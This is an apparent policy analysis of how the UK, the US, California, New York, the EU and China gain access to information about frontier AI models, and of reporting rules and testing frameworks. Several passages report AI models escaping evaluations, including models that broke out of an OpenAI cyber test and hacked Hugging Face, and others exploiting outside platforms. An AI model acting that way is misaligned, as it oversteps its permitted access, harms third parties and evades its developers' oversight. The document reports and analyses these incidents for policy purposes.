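On 11 October The Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its decision. Butcher credits private lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, and says the change restored the institute's access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters account in The Straits Times, says more cautiously that the companies can give Britain early access without getting into trouble with the administration. That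 leaves the choice with the companies, and neither account establishes that Anthropic then handed over Mythos 5.1.

UK AISI has since published results for a newer OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra. Its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a simulated company network whose designers followed proper security practice and did not deliberately plant a way in. The model broke into the network in all 12 attempts. If its true success rate were 78 percent, it would succeed 12 times in a row only about one time in 20, so the true rate is probably higher. The fastest attempt took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in compute, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). But the testers had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start.

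*GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) responded that organisations must reassess their resilience now. The testing is of practical use to Britain because the institute measures what a model can do and the NCSC turns the results into advice for hospitals, companies and government departments. That advice is most useful if it arrives before attackers have the model. The institute published these results on 1 December, after OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, so publication alone doesn't prove that British testers had access before the release.

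### The American case for going first

A model that finds software flaws quickly can help defenders fix them or help attackers exploit them. The White House argues that if American agencies use such a model first, they can repair their own systems before anyone else learns about the flaws. Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a republished Reuters story, gives this as the reason for the request. Each additional group with access also increases the risk that the model, or a list of the flaws it has found, will leak.

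This is a good reason for a short delay, but it doesn't explain why Britain in particular should wait. Anthropic had already given Mythos 5.1 to some American organisations, and a British government testing team is not obviously a greater risk than all of them. Americans and Britons also use much of the same software, so a flaw that British testers report may need fixing in the United States too. A hostile state might also target the labs directly instead of UK AISI. Geoffrey Irving, formerly the institute's chief scientist, told The Guardian that the companies' security would not stop an adversarial country from stealing their models.

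The senior official who spoke to Politico also gave a reason that had little to do with security: "Because they're American companies". On this view, Washington is entitled to see the models first whether or not British access is dangerous. Many governments would feel the same about strategic technology developed at home. But the request, as reported, had no fixed deadline and lasted until the Americans had finished testing, which is much harder for an ally to plan around than a two-week delay.

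### What dependent allies can do

The June directive made the institute's access to American models look fragile, because the companies gave it voluntarily and Washington could suddenly end it. RUSI argues that restrictions like this encourage other countries to seek "AI sovereignty", the ability to build and run advanced AI without depending on foreign suppliers. The European Commission had just announced measures for technological sovereignty, and a British coalition that includes the defence companies BAE Systems, Babcock and Thales UK had said it would design the country's first "fully sovereign" frontier model.

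Britain could use a model of its own to defend its networks if the US government cut off access to American models again. That model would be expensive to train and might still be weaker than the best American ones. The British government would also still need an invitation to find out what OpenAI or Anthropic had built before their models went on sale.

Open-weight models are a cheaper alternative. Nobody can withdraw a model that a government has already downloaded, and UK AISI estimates that in July the best ones were only four to seven months behind the frontier on cyber tasks. Many of them are Chinese, though. RUSI notes that Singapore's national AI programme builds on Alibaba's Qwen, and warns that restricting American models could increase China's influence. An American official who wants to protect the country's lead would have to weigh that risk against the benefit of going first.

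Britain's skill at testing may be its best protection. The labs want to know about their models' flaws, and UK AISI has been a useful partner to CAISI. A country that only bought American models would have less to offer in return. Britain's expertise gives Washington a reason to keep it involved, but it didn't prevent the September request.

RUSI also recommends shared standards for who gets access to new models, when, and on what terms. Each lab now negotiates alone, and one that the government has just called a supply chain risk can't easily refuse a "voluntary" request. A common standard would give companies better grounds to resist informal pressure. But it wouldn't protect British testers from another export control directive, which an American company must obey whatever it has promised its partners abroad.

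## What American labs tell the federal government

UK AISI depends on invitations from labs because Britain has no authority over companies in San Francisco. The US government does, and for about a year it required labs to report on their models. President Trump revoked the order behind those reports on his first day back in office. Since then, labs have decided for themselves what to share with the federal government, apart from what some state laws now require.

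### The reporting rule of 2023

Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Its reporting rule relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that helps the president keep American industry ready to supply the armed forces. The Act is an odd basis for overseeing AI, but it lets the president require reports, take sworn testimony and inspect a company's records and premises. The Commerce Department justified using the Act in a proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024). It said makers of military equipment and cyber security software were building AI into their products, so the government needed to know who was developing the most powerful models and how reliable and secure those models were.

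Under the order, published in the Federal Register (2023), a company that was developing a large enough model, or intended to, had to report:

- its current and planned training, and how it protected that work from sophisticated attackers
- who owned and held the weights, and how it protected them
- the results of its red-team tests, in which testers look for dangerous abilities and flaws, and what it had done in response

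Until official guidance on testing came out, the test results had to cover biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, influencing real or virtual events, and whether the model could copy itself. Anyone with a large enough computing cluster also had to report its location and total computing power. Cottier and Bye had to work out roughly the same information from cooling towers at Horinger.

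The order also directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models on their chips. Those reports could have shown the federal government some of the computing power that Chinese companies rent.

The department's Bureau of Industry and Security sent companies a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024. In September it proposed quarterly reports. By 15 April, for example, a company would have to declare any large training run or cluster it planned for the six months to 15 October. The bureau would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. A company with nothing new to declare would have to confirm this for seven quarters before it could stop. The bureau estimated that the companies together would spend 5,000 hours a year on the reports, which is little for firms of this size.

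Outsiders don't know what the companies reported. The Act bars the government from publishing such answers unless the president decides that withholding them is contrary to the national defence. The bureau said only that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds, a surprisingly vague estimate given that it had sent out its survey more than seven months earlier.

The Commerce Department had not finalised its quarterly reporting rule when Trump revoked Biden's AI executive order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The revocation left the Defense Production Act in place, so a president could order a similar survey as long as Congress keeps the Act in force.

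### What the threshold would have missed

The order applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The higher threshold was aimed at the next generation of models, and the bureau acknowledged in 2024 that it "exceeds all or virtually all models in use".

The rule of thumb used earlier for DeepSeek's V3 also works for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. If Meta used the same amount of text as DeepSeek:

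6 × 405 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

| Training run | FLOP | Compared with the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 3 percent |
| Llama 3.1 405B | About 3.6 × 10²⁵ | 36 percent |
| 100 days on the whole of Colossus 2 | 4.5 × 10²⁷ | 45 times |

DeepSeek is Chinese and would not have had to report, but an American start-up could have done the same run and turned the result into something like R1 without telling the government. It would not have had to report its chips either. The cluster threshold was 10²⁰ operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic, and DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s come to about 2 percent of that. The order didn't specify the precision, so a company that counted in 8-bit arithmetic would have reached the threshold with half as many chips.

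A fixed threshold also becomes less useful over time. At the low end of the range Barnett cites, better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year. At that rate, a model that needed 10²⁶ FLOP in late 2023 would need only about 10²⁵ two years later. The largest companies would also cross the threshold with routine work, since Colossus 2 could do 10²⁶ FLOP in just over two days. The order told the Commerce Department to keep the thresholds up to date, but the department had little time to do so.

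The proposed rule also had a possible loophole. It counted the compute in a training run, whereas the order counted the compute used to train a model. A lab that built up a model through several runs, each below 10²⁶ FLOP, might have argued that it had nothing to report. The bureau was still inviting comments on the thresholds, so a final version could have fixed this.

These flaws matter most for small, efficient labs. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were the most likely to train above the threshold, and the rule would have given officials regular reports on the labs' plans before anyone had a model to test.

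### Testing by agreement

In 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic also agreed to let a new Commerce Department institute test their models. The institute, since renamed CAISI, and the agreements both continued after the change of president. On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to the AI Law Wiki (2026). Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reports that the department had renegotiated the two older agreements to reflect the priorities of the Commerce secretary and the AI Action Plan.

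The agreements let CAISI test models before and after their public release and do related research. At least sometimes, its testers can use models with the safeguards switched off, as they did when comparing American models with Kimi K3. Testing models directly is much better than reading a company's own test results, because the testers can choose the questions and rerun any test that gives a surprising result.

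But the government learns little about a lab from testing its models. As publicly described, the agreements don't require companies to report their computing clusters, their planned training runs or how they protect their model weights. The companies also choose when to submit a model.

CAISI's budget is small for its job. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, puts it at $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's. If CAISI spent all of that on the five companies, it would have $2 million for each and nothing left for testing Chinese models.

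### The order of June 2026

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. According to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, Trump had planned to sign it on 21 May but postponed it over concerns that it would harm American competitiveness. An earlier version would have given the government 90 days with a new model before release, while the final one allows up to 30.

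The text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told several agencies to do two things within 60 days. They had to develop classified benchmarks for measuring how well models can hack, and a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials. The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with the developers. Under it, a lab can:

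1. ask whether a model it is developing qualifies
2. give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners"
3. work with the government to choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen their defences

The law firm Ropes & Gray called the NSA's role a significant choice because it puts an intelligence agency in charge of evaluating commercial products. The NSA is not allowed to secretly collect information about an American lab's domestic work, but the lab can agree to show it an unreleased model. The agency knows a great deal about hacking, so it should be a good judge of a model's hacking abilities. Classified benchmarks, like CAISI's private tests, are hard to train for.

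The drawback is that a lab may not know in advance whether its model qualifies, and outside experts cannot point out mistakes in the threshold, as they could when the Commerce Department invited comments on its 2024 proposal.

The order covers much less than its predecessor did:

| Question about a lab | 2023 order | CAISI agreements, as described | June 2026 order |
|---|---|---|---|
| How capable is the best internal model? | Red-team results | Tests of models the lab submits | Hacking tests of models the lab submits |
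| How much compute does it have? | Location and size of large clusters | No | No |
| What are its key methods? | Perhaps, as part of training activities | Perhaps, through joint research | No |
| How much of its research does AI do? | No | No | No |
| How good is its security? | Protection of training and weights | No | No |
| What does it plan to do? | Training planned in the next six months, under the 2024 proposal | No | Planned releases, and any models in development that the lab raises |

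The other big difference between the 2024 proposal and the June order is timing. Suppose a lab starts a 100-day training run on 1 August. Its staff then use the model for 42 days, as Anthropic's did with Mythos Preview, and the first outside partners get it on 21 December. Under the 2024 proposal, the lab would have had to declare the run by 15 April, 250 days before the release. Under the June order, the 30-day access period would start on 21 November at the earliest, and the lab could decline to take part.

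The April declaration would have described a plan, so officials couldn't have learned from it how capable the model would be. But they would have known a large run was coming and would have had months to ask about it.

The order says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing or requires government approval before release. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) took this to mean that the administration wanted to see advanced systems without setting up a formal approval process. But this limit applies only to powers under that section, and it didn't stop the Commerce Department from using export controls against Anthropic ten days later.

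### The unpublished framework

The agencies finished the framework by the 1 August deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August White House staff went through the final version with a larger group of companies, including Nvidia. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only companies taking part would receive the details. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

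Most of what outsiders know about the White House framework comes from people familiar with the August meeting. Ramkumar (2026) reports in the Wall Street Journal article *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* that the framework covers only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would probably have to deal with the government, while Meta and SpaceX, which owns xAI, might not. People familiar with the framework told Ramkumar that companies and officials could disagree about what counts as state of the art.

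American open-weight models are exempt (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). There is a reasonable argument for this. The best open-weight models were several months behind the frontier in UK AISI's hacking tests, and if that continues, agencies will normally see a dangerous ability in a closed model first. They can also download an open-weight model as soon as it is released and test it as much as they like.

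But nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release, which makes early testing more valuable if the model is dangerous. The exemption also means that a company can work on a very capable model for months without showing it to the government, as long as it plans to publish the weights. That would be a serious gap if an American open-weight lab caught up with the frontier.

The White House has good reason to keep the benchmarks secret, since labs could otherwise prepare for them. It has weaker reasons to hide the rest. The order says the framework should deal with confidentiality, insider threats and intellectual property, and publishing rules on these subjects would not reveal any test questions. The order doesn't classify the framework, but an official told Axios that "just because things are unclassified" doesn't mean the White House will "broadcast them to everyone".

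Smaller companies have the most to complain about. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* pointed out that a company left out of the briefing would have to decide, without knowing the terms, whether to join. Critics in Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) warned that the government might be quietly deciding who got a head start. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objected that the public would not learn which companies took part, how the government judged their models, or who the trusted partners were. Allies, some of which had hoped to be trusted partners, don't know either.

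### The September accord and its deadlines

In late September, after several reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control, Trump invited the heads of AI companies to the White House and announced a voluntary safety accord. He asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing". OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed the accord, but Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, did not.

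Trump set up the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October and chose Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to lead it. Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists the other members as Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

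The accord contained four commitments but no dates. In early December, the companies and the Force agreed on some, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

| What each company has promised | By the end of |
|---|---|
| A safety monitoring team of its own staff | December 2026 |
| An auditor from outside the company | December 2026 |
| A public plan, with dates, for technical safety controls | December 2026 |
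| Basic in-house rules for those controls | January 2027 |
| A compliance review by independent board members (a goal, not a firm promise) | January 2027 |

The auditors could be the most useful part, because an auditor inside the company could look at internal models, training plans and security, while a tester who receives a model shortly before release sees only that model. But a promise to hire an auditor doesn't entitle the government to read the audit. The companies can still decide how much the auditor sees, and they could meet the December deadline by signing a contract, since there is no deadline for finishing the audit.

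As of early November, the administration had not said how it would check that companies were keeping their promises, according to ABC News. Until it does, the accord gives officials a contact at each company and a list of topics to ask about, but no regular information.

### An intelligence chief as the main contact

Because Clayton holds both jobs, he is well placed to have analysts use intelligence on Chinese labs to check American labs' claims about their lead. He can also arrange for companies to receive warnings about foreign spies, which gives them a reason to talk to him.

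His appointment gives the intelligence agencies no new power over American companies, so they still need consent or another lawful basis to collect information from a lab. But because he now leads those agencies and is also the president's main representative to AI companies, a lab may find it hard to tell which role he is acting in. A company that describes a security weakness to the Force, for example, would want to know whether the NSA will hear about it and what it may do with the information. Clear written rules about who sees such information would help, but the administration doesn't appear to have published any.

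Foreign customers might also be uneasy about a lab that deals closely with an intelligence chief, even if the two never discuss customers' data. Ropes & Gray warned in June that sending models to an American signals intelligence agency could trouble the home governments of non-American developers. A European bank that uses Claude or ChatGPT may have similar doubts about its supplier.

Gold (2026) reports in *The national intelligence chief steering AI* that Clayton has made a good start, with mostly positive reviews in Washington. Gold says the Force is focusing on using current law to make companies behave responsibly. Ferguson's membership matters because the FTC can order companies to file special reports on their business. That power is meant for consumer protection and competition, so it would be an awkward way to ask about hacking ability, but it doesn't depend on the companies' goodwill.

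### The testing centre moves closer to the White House

CAISI's position has become less secure as the White House has taken more interest in its work. In June, administration officials told it to pause public reports on its model reviews while they implemented the new order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. CAISI and UK AISI still published their joint assessment of Kimi K3 in July, but that is a Chinese model, and by August Congress was asking why reports had stopped.

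In October, the administration was planning to move three senior officials from the centre, by then called CAISSI, to the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing a report in The Information, says they would answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. About six months earlier, the Commerce secretary had invited both men to help run the centre. Cairncross's office also asked labs to keep new models from British testers until American testers had finished with them.

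Two former officials told the Associated Press in November that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre still had no permanent director, and the head of its parent institute was filling in. Critics feared the White House could alter or suppress findings to please the industry. Others thought being closer to the president might bring the centre more influence and money.

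A small office in the Commerce Department can easily find something alarming and fail to get anyone's attention. That is less likely if its staff work for the president's advisers, but those advisers also promote American AI. A tester who expects them to dislike a result may describe it more gently, and the advisers might never find out.

No public evidence shows that anyone has changed a finding. The end of regular reports makes this harder to check, though, because outside researchers can't compare the centre's results with their own. It also means Congress may know much less than the White House about models that both might want to regulate.

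### The case for voluntary access, and its limits

Voluntary arrangements are usually quicker to set up than permanent rules. The agencies designed the June framework in 60 days, while the quarterly reporting rule was still unfinished almost 15 months after Biden's order. But mandatory requests can be quick too, as when the Commerce Department sent out its survey 88 days after the order, under powers Congress had granted decades earlier.

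A better argument is that labs may share more with a government they trust. A cooperative lab can show testers how to get the best results from its model, switch off its safeguards and explain odd behaviour. A company answering a legal demand may have its lawyers check every sentence and volunteer nothing. Labs do sometimes volunteer important information. OpenAI and Anthropic told the US government about weaknesses in widely used cryptography before announcing them in December 2026. The government might have heard later if officials had treated both companies as suspects.

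A government can also combine the two by requiring companies by law to report basic facts, such as the existence of a new model and the size of a cluster, and leaving detailed testing to agreements. Companies would have less reason to resent filling out a short form than undergoing an inspection.

Either side can end a voluntary arrangement. A lab might stop submitting models after an embarrassing result, or a new administration might lose interest in testing. Biden's compulsory rule was no more durable, since one signature ended it, but an Act of Congress would be harder to undo.

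The most serious weakness concerns models that a lab never plans to release. The June order lets a lab ask about any model in development, but its 30-day access period is tied to a release, so that period never begins if the lab keeps a model to speed up its own research. Such a model could matter more than any on sale, because it might help the lab make rapid progress that nobody outside could see. The 2023 order covered any model that was large enough, whether or not the company planned to sell it.

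### How voluntary it is

No law requires a lab to join the framework, and *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the government as inviting labs rather than compelling them. Still, refusing would be risky for the leading companies.

In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, written for the law firm Skadden, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues note that the order sets no penalty for staying out, but warn that a company that stays out could find it harder to win government contracts, get federal help with cybersecurity, or become a trusted partner. Industry executives told Ramkumar that skipping the review would be dangerous if someone later found a safety problem. OpenAI delayed its latest tools while the administration finished the framework.

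The government has also shown that it can stop a release. After the Commerce Department's June directive, Anthropic knew it could lose access to its own market overnight. According to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, CNBC's sources said in July that the companies would need government approval for the lists of partners who could use their most powerful hacking models. These partners get access through Anthropic's Glasswing programme and OpenAI's Daybreak programme. A White House official denied that the government approves releases and said taking part was voluntary.

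"Voluntary" is therefore misleading for Anthropic and OpenAI when they have a powerful new model to release. They can refuse to show it to the government, but they have good reason to think they would lose more than 30 days by refusing. The word is more accurate for Meta and SpaceX, which the framework may not cover, and for developers of open-weight models, which it exempts.

That description also fairly fits what labs say about models they keep to themselves. Washington's strongest threat is to delay or block a release, which means little to a lab with nothing to release. Officials could still withhold contracts, but only if they suspected the lab was hiding something.

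## Disclosure required by law in California, New York, the EU and China

California and the European Union (EU) require frontier labs to disclose certain information about their models, and New York will from January 2027. China requires companies to file details of AI services before launching them to the Chinese public. Illinois has also passed a law on frontier models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

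| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and Code of Practice | China: 2023 measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Developers of models above 10²⁶ FLOP, with the fullest duties for those with over $500 million in revenue | Much the same companies | Anyone selling a general-purpose model in the EU, with the strictest duties above 10²⁵ FLOP | Companies offering generative AI to the public in mainland China |
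| What | Safety framework, a report with each release, serious incidents, summaries of risk from internal use | Much the same | Notice of large models, safety framework, model report, serious incidents | Security assessment, details of the algorithm and training data |
| When | Incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk; internal-use summaries about every three months | Incidents within 72 hours | Notice within two weeks; model report by release; incidents within 2 to 15 days | Before public launch |
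| To whom | State Office of Emergency Services; frameworks and release reports go online | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The European Commission's AI Office | Cyberspace Administration of China |
| Internal models? | Yes, in summary | Yes, in summary | Mostly only those the lab means to sell | No |
| Who may pass it on | State officials may send incident and employee reports to Washington; the law doesn't mention sending internal-use summaries | Much as in California | The Commission, to foreign regulators that have a confidentiality agreement with it | Inspectors must protect trade secrets, but other state bodies can ask for themselves |
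| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Suspension of the service, and fines under other laws |

### California and internal models

In September 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, which mostly requires companies to describe what they are doing. A year earlier, he had vetoed a tougher bill, SB 1047. That bill would have required developers to be able to shut their models down promptly and to undergo annual outside audits, according to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026).

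California's compute threshold is the same as in Biden's revoked order, but more compute counts toward it. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes. A lab therefore can't stay under the threshold by building a model in several smaller runs, as it might have done under the 2024 federal proposal.

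A large developer must publish and follow a framework explaining how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

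When the developer releases a model, it must also publish a report summarizing its risk assessments and how far outsiders took part in them. But release means making the model available to a third party, so a lab that keeps a model to itself doesn't have to publish a report on it.

The law also requires a large developer to send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. The developer must do this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses and reports to the office. The summaries are confidential, and the office may show them only to staff who need to know.

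No federal rule requires similar disclosure, so California's Office of Emergency Services has a stronger legal claim to information about OpenAI's internal models than the NSA does. But how much the office learns depends on the company. A lab could truthfully write that it had assessed its newest model and found the risk acceptable, without giving any test scores. The law doesn't entitle the office to see the full assessment or try the model.

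The summaries can also arrive late. In the earlier example of a 100-day training run, staff began using the model on 9 November and the lab released it on 21 December. If the lab had sent its last quarterly summary on 8 November, the next would be due in early February, seven weeks after the release. The summaries are therefore more useful for models that a lab keeps in-house for a long time, which are the ones that Washington's June 2026 order handles worst.

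California also forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. Lying to federal officials was already a crime, so the new rule matters more for what labs tell customers, journalists and the state.

### What California's first year produced

SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and its first big test came in July. According to a California State Assembly analysis, OpenAI was running a cyber security evaluation on two advanced models with their usual safety restrictions reduced or switched off. The models broke out of the test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The state said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

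The law's definitions make that conclusion easier to understand. A developer has to report a "critical safety incident", which means one of four things:

1. someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury
2. a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm
3. the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
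4. a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

Nobody was hurt or killed at Hugging Face, and the damage was presumably far less than $1 billion. Only the fourth item could have applied, and only if officials found both deception and a materially higher risk of catastrophe. An AI system can therefore break into another company's computers without its developer having to report it to California.

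The first item has a worse gap, because if nobody was injured, SB 53 would not require Anthropic to report that Chinese spies had copied the weights of its best model. The state would learn of the theft only if Anthropic or an employee chose to report it.

Officials also cannot widen the definition on their own. Earlier drafts would have let the Attorney General revise some of the law's definitions, but the final version instead has the Department of Technology make recommendations to the legislature, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. Those recommendations cover only which models and developers the law applies to.

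*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment study led by Scott Singer, describes SB 53 as a way of generating evidence. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies check their claims. The study finds that risks that were hypothetical when the law passed were documented within a year, as models exploited unknown software flaws and got into outside databases. It concludes that California still needs to strengthen independent evaluation, prepare for AI that fully automates AI research, and make sure companies report enough about serious incidents.

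The Carnegie study also leaves some basic choices open, such as how detailed a company's framework should be and how officials should sort through incident reports. One contributor has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and an outside adviser has joined OpenAI.

There is no official count of incidents yet. The office's first annual report, with anonymous and combined figures, is due from January 2027. A low count could mean that labs had few serious incidents, that they did not report them, or that the definition left most of them out. The state's own account of the year favours the last explanation. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) cites dozens of recent cases in which models escaped from tests and exploited flaws on outside platforms.

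California learned more through an investigation of OpenAI, which Attorney General Rob Bonta opened in September. About two weeks later he subpoenaed the company for details of its models' security and risks (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). In November he sued OpenAI, blaming the hack on its lack of safeguards (LAist, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, 2026). A subpoena can obtain internal documents that SB 53 does not require the company to hand over, but an investigator has to know what to ask about, and in this case the incident was already public.

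OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but a month after the hack it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Governor Newsom then signed two laws on AI auditing, neither of which requires labs to hire an auditor, and asked experts for stronger measures. Their report, published on 18 November, recommends wider incident reporting, disclosure of how far labs have automated their research, and mandatory outside checks throughout training, development and use. It also proposes letting the state shut down dangerous models in an emergency. The legislature would have to pass most of these measures, and Moses notes that California bills normally take effect the following January unless two-thirds of legislators vote to speed them up.

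### Employees who speak up

SB 53 also protects some employees who report dangers. A developer may not punish them for reporting, or bind them by contract to stay silent, if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law's reporting rules. They may report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, or a manager with the power to investigate.

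That last option gives Washington a source of information created by state law. A safety researcher at a San Francisco lab can tell a federal official about a dangerous internal model, and California law will protect the researcher's job. Harris and Harris heard that labs were cracking down on technical staff who talked to the government. An employee covered by the law could sue over such treatment. If the employee showed that the disclosure contributed to the punishment, the lab would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the disclosure.

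The protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticised late amendments that narrowed eligibility. An engineer who trains a model but has no safety duties would have to rely on California's older whistleblower law, which protects people who report legal violations. Neither law clearly protects someone who tells the government only that a lab's internal model is much better than outsiders realise, since that isn't in itself a danger or a violation. Yet it may be exactly what an intelligence analyst wants to know.

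Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, give monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports with directors and officers each quarter. The channel should help a company's board learn of problems that managers would prefer to keep quiet, but the government doesn't see these reports.

### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, on condition that legislators amend it to resemble SB 53. They did so in 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The final version cut the maximum fines the legislature had approved from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation, and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

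New York's most important difference from California is its shorter deadline, which requires a company to report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it occurred, instead of within 15 days of discovering it. This will probably become the effective national deadline, since the same few companies are subject to both laws and would have little reason to withhold from California a report they had already sent to New York. But the final text takes most of its definitions from California's SB 53, so it covers the same narrow set of incidents.

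New York also chose a different kind of recipient, a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers and is used to handling companies' confidential information. That experience may help the office ask good follow-up questions, but bank examiners don't normally assess whether a model can evade its developer's control.

### Brussels

The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models apply to any company that sells one in the EU, wherever the company is based. The law firm Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act* calls these rules the closest existing parallel to SB 53. They came into force in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

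The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of the American states' threshold. By the earlier estimate, a model like Llama 3.1 405B would exceed the EU threshold but not the states'. DeepSeek's V3, at a third of the EU threshold, would fall below both.

A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. At the rate calculated earlier, all of Colossus 2 running together would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about five hours, so a lab planning a frontier run knows beforehand that it will cross the threshold. The Commission's guidelines therefore ask companies to estimate total training compute before the main training run begins.

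In the example of a run that starts on 1 August, EU officials should therefore hear about it by 15 August. That is 128 days before release, and 98 days before the earliest date the lab might give the US government access under the June order. Like the declarations the Commerce Department proposed in 2024, the notice would alert officials to a large run without revealing how capable the model would be.

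Companies provide more detail later, mainly under the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that sets out one way to comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Signatories give the AI Office their safety framework and, by the time they put a model on the European market, a report on its capabilities, the tests they ran, the remaining risks and why they consider those risks acceptable. Under the Act, the office can also request technical documentation, including the model's design, the compute used to train it and how long training took.

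Companies that didn't sign the EU's code of practice must show in some other way that they comply with the AI Act. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, test a model itself, seek access to source code, and order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. A company with $20 billion of revenue could face a fine of $600 million, compared with up to $1 million per violation in California. Once a company sells a model like Mythos in Europe, the AI Office can require access to it instead of relying on the company's cooperation.

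The EU AI Act is weaker on models that labs don't sell. A recital, one of the explanatory passages at the start of the Act, exempts a model used purely for internal processes that are not essential to providing a product and do not affect people's rights. A lab could argue that this covers a model it uses only for research. The Commission might reply that a model that helps train the lab's products is essential to providing them. Until this is settled, labs have a plausible reason to tell the Commission little about models they never intend to sell.

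### What Washington has no right to be told

The differences are easiest to see by following a few events at an American lab that has signed the Code.

| Event | Must the lab tell California? | Must it tell Brussels? | Must it tell Washington? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It starts a very large training run for a model it will sell worldwide | No | Yes, within two weeks | No |
| A spy copies the weights of a model on sale, and nobody is hurt | No | Yes, within five days | Not under any AI law |
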